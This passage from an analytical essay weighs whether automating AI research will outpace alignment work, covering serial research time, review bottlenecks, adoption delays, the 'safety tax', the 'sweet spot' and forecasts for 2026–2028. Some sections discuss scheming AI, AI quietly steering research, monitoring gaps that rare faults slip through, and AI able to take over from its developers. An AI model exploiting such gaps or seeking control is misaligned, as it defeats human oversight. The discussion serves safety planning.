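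The author also held a pilot interview with a researcher as a first step towards a better study. One lesson was to avoid asking people to rate things on abstract scales from 1 to 10, although the forecast itself relies on such ratings. The author would rather break each field into the tasks its researchers do and find out which of them AI can take over.

The forecast leaves out how easily researchers can divide a field's work among many agents, which steps still need people, and whether problems get harder over time. It also assumes that labour stays in its field, which makes compute look like a tighter limit on capability research than it may be. If pretraining researchers run out of chips, a company can move their agents to scaffolding, which needs fewer chips, or to efficiency research, which would free chips for everyone else if it succeeded.

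One reader objected to averaging over whether AI systems will be scheming. If they are, safety research would suffer badly, and if they aren't, safety and capability research may speed up about equally, so an average describes neither case well. The author agreed that a more sophisticated model should separate the two cases, and had already halved the factor's weight to allow for the uncertainty. Removing the scheming factor entirely leaves a gap of 0.94, so capability research still leads, but by less.

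The same reader expected capability research to lose some of its lead on feedback. Once AI systems can do most tasks that take a week, testing whether a new one is better may also take a week, unless researchers find a quicker substitute. Pretraining researchers already have one, which is to measure how well a model predicts text, and efficiency researchers don't need one because they hold capability constant. Feedback would slow in the other three capability fields, and if their feedback scores fell to 4, the gap would shrink to about 0.72. The reader thought that many safety questions would still allow short experiments, but Chen and colleagues are less optimistic.

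Another reader noticed that all five capability fields aim to improve today's language models. None of them covers discoveries like the transformer, or OpenAI's early experiments showing how much models improve with scale. The forecast therefore assumes that capability research can make a lot of progress without much creativity. The author agreed and said that the forecast becomes significantly less relevant if advanced AI is developed in another way.

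If capability research turned out to need as much insight as safety research, the engineering factor would no longer affect the comparison and the gap would fall to 0.86. It could fall further if researchers needed very large experiments to tell whether new ideas work, as the transformer's advantage at scale suggests they might. But a new kind of AI could also make much existing safety research obsolete, including methods for looking inside language models. Safety researchers would then have to start again on systems they understood less well.

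## What automation cannot hurry, and when its help arrives

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, doubts that speeding up all AI research equally would do alignment much harm. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that AI able to double the pace of AI research could probably also speed up alignment research a great deal. In his view, AI would bring both forward, so recursive self-improvement would not by itself quickly put the world in danger.

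If every process that matters ran ten times as fast, including how quickly reviewers read and governments pass laws, events would happen in the same order and people would be as well prepared for each new AI system as they would have been without the speedup. But AI won't speed up everything equally. Christiano's argument works only if alignment doesn't depend on the processes that stay slow much more than capability research does.

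Some economic models suggest that going faster can reduce risk. Suppose a certain level of technology carries a 2% risk of catastrophe each year until something better replaces it. The total risk is about 18% over ten years at that level, and about 10% over five. This favours speed when the danger comes from staying at one level. But the fear about automated AI research is mostly about moving up to systems that nobody has studied, where speed doesn't have this advantage. Each move has its own risk, which is greater when people have had less time to prepare.

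In the same essay, Christiano also expects AI to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition in years, or possibly months, and says that this speed makes alignment harder.

### Work that has to happen in order

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a toy model in which calendar time matters more than the amount of labour. In the model, aligning human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces that each take one person 25 years, and adding people doesn't speed them up.

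If human-level AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If some researchers bring it two years closer, nobody can finish the four long pieces before it arrives, even if the world gets all 900 years of the divisible work in exchange. Soares was criticising researchers who defend work that advances capabilities by saying it advances alignment even more. In his view, they use up scarce time to get divisible work, which is not scarce.

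The long pieces in Soares's model represent the search for the right concepts. He thinks technical fields often build on subtly bad ideas until a younger generation, less attached to those ideas, learns enough to see the problem and replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, a few years won't be enough, however many people join. He also observes that talented newcomers to alignment usually start a new line of research, so quadrupling the number of researchers doesn't finish any existing line in a quarter of the time.

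The model assumes that people do the thinking, but AI may shorten serial thought as well as add labour. Lermen estimates that a frontier model outputs about 1,000 tokens a second, while a person reads about four words a second. If an AI needed as many words as a person to think through a 25-year piece of work, but worked 240 times as fast, it would finish in 38 days. Developers also don't have to wait for a new generation of researchers to grow up, since they can start a new agent without the ideas its predecessors favoured.

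That estimate is generous to AI. Agents may need many more words than an expert to reach the same insight, and they have to wait while experiments run. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested never fundamentally changed course in six days. A fresh copy of a model is also less of a new start than a new generation of people, because it has the same training as the copy it replaces.

Still, a uniform speed-up doesn't change which finishes first in Soares's example. If all research goes ten times as fast, human-level AI arrives in 2.6 years and the longest alignment work takes 2.5. But if the serial part of alignment goes only nine times as fast, it takes 2.8 years and finishes too late. Soares chose numbers with very little slack, so we can't infer from them how likely this outcome is.

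A small part that AI can't shorten at all causes more delay. If one year of each 25-year piece of work can't be shortened and the rest goes a hundred times as fast, the other 24 years take under three months. The whole piece then takes about 15 months, while human-level AI arrives in just over three months.

Capability research could also have long serial parts, as one of Soares's readers pointed out. If human-level AI depends on an insight that takes decades to find, capability researchers are in the same position as alignment researchers. If it needs only more chips and a lot of engineering, they have an advantage, because engineering divides well among many workers. The serial-time argument is therefore strongest if alignment needs new concepts and capability research doesn't, and much weaker if both fields will advance mostly through experiments.

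### Reading, testing and adopting the results

Human review is one step that AI doesn't shorten much. Lermen compares what agents write with what people can read, assuming 10,000 agents that work at the speed given above and together produce roughly 10^12 tokens a day. A thousand researchers who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week get through a little under 10^8 words a day, so they could read about one word in every 10,000 that the agents write.

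The estimate assumes that the agents are rarely idle and have enough chips for their experiments. It also counts all of their reasoning, most of which nobody would want to read. Christiano expects checking work to be much easier than producing it in nearly every field. But even if a reviewer needed to read only a hundredth of what the agents write, the thousand researchers would still fall short by a factor of about a hundred.

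They could instead read a random sample, which would catch common faults but usually miss rare ones. If each report is 10,000 words long, the agents write 100 million reports a day and the researchers can read 10,000. A fault that affects one report in a thousand would appear in about ten of those, so reviewers who could recognise it would almost certainly notice. If the fault affects one report in a million, a day's sample has only a 1% chance of including it. Sampling also won't reveal that two sound reports contradict each other unless someone happens to read both.

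Reviewers also get tired of checking. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation in which people stopped double-checking after a system had been right for a while, and false alarms have a similar effect. Even after a correct warning that a model is misaligned, researchers still have to work out how to fix it, which takes more time.

A careful outside review can take months. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If C, the research multiplier for capabilities, doubled every six months, it would rise by about a third during a review of that length. If it doubled every month, it would rise nearly sixfold, and the findings would be badly out of date when they were published.

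Some trials are slow because they measure something that happens slowly. To learn whether the people who supervise an AI stay alert for three months, someone has to watch them for three months. Agents could run a thousand such trials at once but couldn't finish one in a week. Simulating the people would be quicker, but the result would be only as good as the simulation. Capability researchers also have to wait for training runs and new chips, which slows the growth of C and gives safety researchers more time.

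Institutions may be slower still. Christiano notes that people often settle disagreements about method by waiting to see what fails. He also notes that companies will probably be able to sell useful AI without solving alignment, so failures might not settle those disagreements in time. In 2019 he thought humanity had about a 50% chance of rising to a new challenge with very large stakes, and the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence.

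AI could also help institutions. Carlsmith suggests that it could help design better regulation, inspections that protect companies' secrets, and chips that report how people use them. Much of the design work would go quickly, but treaties would take effect only after governments signed them, and the new chips could monitor data centres only after someone had manufactured and installed them.

### How delay brings compounding back

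The speed of the loop cancels out of the two-equation model only if there are no delays. Suppose that safety researchers get the benefit of each improvement in AI τ months after capability researchers do, and that C doubles every T months. At any moment, safety research is running on the C of τ months ago, which is smaller by a factor of 2^(τ/T). With full pass-through, the safety knowledge gained per unit of capability becomes

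dS/dC = 2^(−τ/T) × qs / (k(1 − s))

The table shows how much of the no-delay figure is left.

| Delay (τ) | C doubles every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 89% | 79% | 50% |
| 3 months | 71% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% | 1.6% |

A three-month delay halves safety progress per unit of capability when T = 3, and cuts it to an eighth when T = 1. The safety team takes just as long to adopt new models in both cases, and falls further behind in the second only because the models improve more during those three months. So faster compounding does leave safety behind, as many people fear, whenever safety research has a delay that capability research doesn't and that delay stays the same length as progress speeds up.

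Gan's model of full automation gives a rough estimate of the effect. C doubles every 5.4 months on average in the model, so safety research would lose about a third of its progress to a three-month delay. But the second half of the capability gain happens so quickly that a safety team with that delay would be using AI from the first half throughout the second.

Delays after the research is done have much the same effect as delays before it starts. If reviewers need three months to check a safety result, people can rely only on what researchers had found three months earlier. When safety knowledge doubles every three months, that is half of what researchers have found by now. A team that gets models three months late and then waits three months for review has a total delay of six months.

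A company can make up for the delay by raising its safety share. A company that starts at 5%, with a three-month delay, would have to raise the share to about 9% if C was doubling every three months, and to about 22% if C was doubling every month. These figures allow for the slower capability growth that a larger share would cause.

The loss depends on the ratio of τ to T. If AI shortens reviews by the same factor as the doubling time of C, the loss stays the same and a single increase in the safety share can make up for it. If reviews always take three months, the loss grows each time the loop speeds up. Late access to models should be the easier delay to remove, since a company can give its safety team new models on the first day. Researchers outside the company often have to wait for a public release, and they will lose more by waiting as progress accelerates.

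### When one field is likeliest to outrun another

The gap between the two fields may also widen and narrow as AI improves. Cotton-Barratt addresses this in an earlier essay about the "safety tax", which is how much people have to invest in safety, relative to capabilities, to keep AI of a given level safe. The tax rises if automation speeds up capability research before safety research, and falls if it speeds up safety research first.

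He expects the tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as people would have few ways to threaten humanity's existence. They would struggle to build an independent base of power or set up a leading AI laboratory in secret, and a company could probably make it difficult for an AI to quietly steer its research if it was watching for this. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, researchers should have worked out much of the theory of aligning it, so the tax should be lower.

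The middle stage is also when automation is most likely to get much further in one field than in another, because AI may then be far better than people at some kinds of research and still mediocre at others. Before that stage, people do most of the work of automating each field, which limits progress everywhere to roughly human speed. After it, AI can automate any field, and a company can choose the balance between fields by how it divides its computing power.

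This argument applies in both directions, since safety research could be the field that gets ahead. Cotton-Barratt thinks capability research is more likely to, because it has better measures of success and may require less philosophical judgement. He suspects that the first advantage is temporary, because systems that understand a field deeply enough can use their own judgement instead of the scores that today's systems need.

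A temporary gap could be serious even if it hardly affected the total amount of safety research. Suppose safety research gets the full speed-up while C rises from 1 to 10, stays at ten times its starting speed while C rises to 30, and then immediately gets the full speed-up again. By C = 100, safety researchers have learned only 9% less than they would have without the interruption. But while C rises from 10 to 30, they learn 45% less, and if Cotton-Barratt is right about the tax, that could be when they most need to learn quickly.

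One reader of the essay doubted that very capable AI would become good at philosophy by default, and put the chance at 30–40% even if the AI was trying to do what people wanted. Cotton-Barratt replied that safety work needs a weaker ability, which is to reason well about questions that have factual answers but that nobody can test yet. How to align the next system is probably one of these questions. An AI could be good at this without having settled what is morally right, but these are also the questions on which people find an AI's answers hardest to check.

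### The sweet spot

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AI can radically improve safety work but can't yet take control from people, given the precautions in place. If Cotton-Barratt's picture is right, this period probably comes just before the safety tax peaks, so it would be the natural time to put large numbers of automated researchers on alignment.

There may be no period when AI can transform alignment research but can't yet overpower its developers. Even if there is, developers might fail to get useful safety work out of their systems, or fail to notice that it has begun. Better precautions would make the period longer, and AI can help with those, for instance by finding and fixing weaknesses in computer security. Different kinds of safety work may also become possible at different times. AI might be able to help governments reach agreements before it can do original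 alignment research.

Even a wide sweet spot could be short. Suppose it lasts for three doublings of C. That is 18 months if C doubles every six months, and three months if C doubles every month. With no delays and full pass-through, automated researchers learn the same amount in both cases. But in 18 months people could run six three-month trials in a row, adjusting each based on the last, while in three months they could run only one.

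A sudden jump in capabilities could skip the sweet spot. It would also disrupt the plan to have each generation of AI help align the next. This is one reason *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* favors continuous progress, even when it is fairly fast. Slow progress also gives governments time to respond to what they see.

This makes the sweet spot an attractive but risky time to slow down. Carlsmith warns that AI at this stage is close to being able to take over and could quickly improve itself if someone used it for capability research. He also doubts that slowing down earlier would use up people's willingness to do so again, since earlier slowdowns might build the habits and agreements that make later ones possible.

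Once AI is able to take over, people have to rely on it choosing not to. Carlsmith thinks they could still use it for safety research, but only if they had already made enough progress on shaping its motives.

### How much time the forecasts leave

Forecasts of how soon this could happen moved much earlier in the autumn of 2026. In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change in expectations. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The November update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at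 virtually all tasks before 2028.

METR's report on Anthropic did the most to change the minds of Lifland and colleagues. They also take it to imply a multiplier of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of reaching that figure by November 2026 at under 4%. When they kept only the model runs that matched this figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. That date moved later when they also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

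A model that gave such a low probability to what METR found may not be a good guide to what happens next, and Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't establish why it was wrong. Most of the new forecasts also depend on METR's estimate, which is very uncertain. But several of the simple extrapolations assume no further acceleration from automation and still give a date in 2027, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on that acceleration.

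In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR measured only how much AI is speeding up AI research. AI could become superhuman at that and still take a long time to surpass experts in other fields, where progress may require data that AI research can't supply. If Tadepalli is right, automated researchers could be extremely good at alignment experiments for years before they surpass people at most other things. If the AI Futures Project is right, this sweet spot may last only months.

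Other forecasters are also less certain that an explosion is close. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. They agree that either figure is high enough to need a serious plan.

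### Whether to leave safety work until AI is better

If AI will soon do research far better and more cheaply, much of today's safety work may be a poor use of time. Carlsmith lists "premature effort" among the ways automating safety research could go wrong. People might struggle for months to get useful work out of one generation of AI when the next would have done it in days.

The gains from waiting could be large, because Lermen's figures for algorithms imply an eightfold improvement in two years. Suppose a funder can spend a budget on automated safety research now or at the end of 2028, and the money will be useless if an intelligence explosion comes first. On Erdil's estimate of that risk, waiting multiplies the expected amount of research by 6.4. If the chance of an explosion by then is 60%, which fits Kokotajlo's view, waiting still multiplies it by 3.2.

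But it is a mistake to maximise the expected amount of research, because a funder who waits will have funded none if the explosion comes early. That is when the world will have had the least time to prepare and will probably need safety research most. If the first few results matter more than the hundredth, it makes sense to spend a good part of the budget now, even though it buys less research than it would later.

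Soares also doubts that much time will remain once AI is nearly powerful enough to be dangerous. He expects several developers to make the same discoveries at about the same time, and weak computer security to let others copy them. He expects excited people to persuade themselves that it is safe to go on. A plan that depends on a long pause at the last moment could fail for any of these reasons.

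The case for waiting is strongest for work that agents can already do quickly once someone has defined a score. A search through known training methods can probably wait for a better model, unless people need the results to keep current systems safe. Delaying work makes less sense when it will take a long time however capable AI is, or when later agents will depend on it. Such work includes developing concepts, building tests of honesty that people have reason to trust, training reviewers, starting long trials and negotiating agreements between companies or governments. If it takes two years and an intelligence explosion might be two years away, people have to start before they know whether the forecast is right.

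Christiano now wants developers to allow more time. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one in three chance that within a year AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government if nobody slows down. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. That plan requires safety research to speed up too, which it can if the symmetry objection is right.

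He nevertheless wants companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal the technology in the middle of the explosion, and a company that saw its models going wrong could no longer slow down. According to the summary of his position in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thinks the pause should last until both security and alignment are ready, and that pressing ahead as fast as possible has a 50% chance of ending disastrously.
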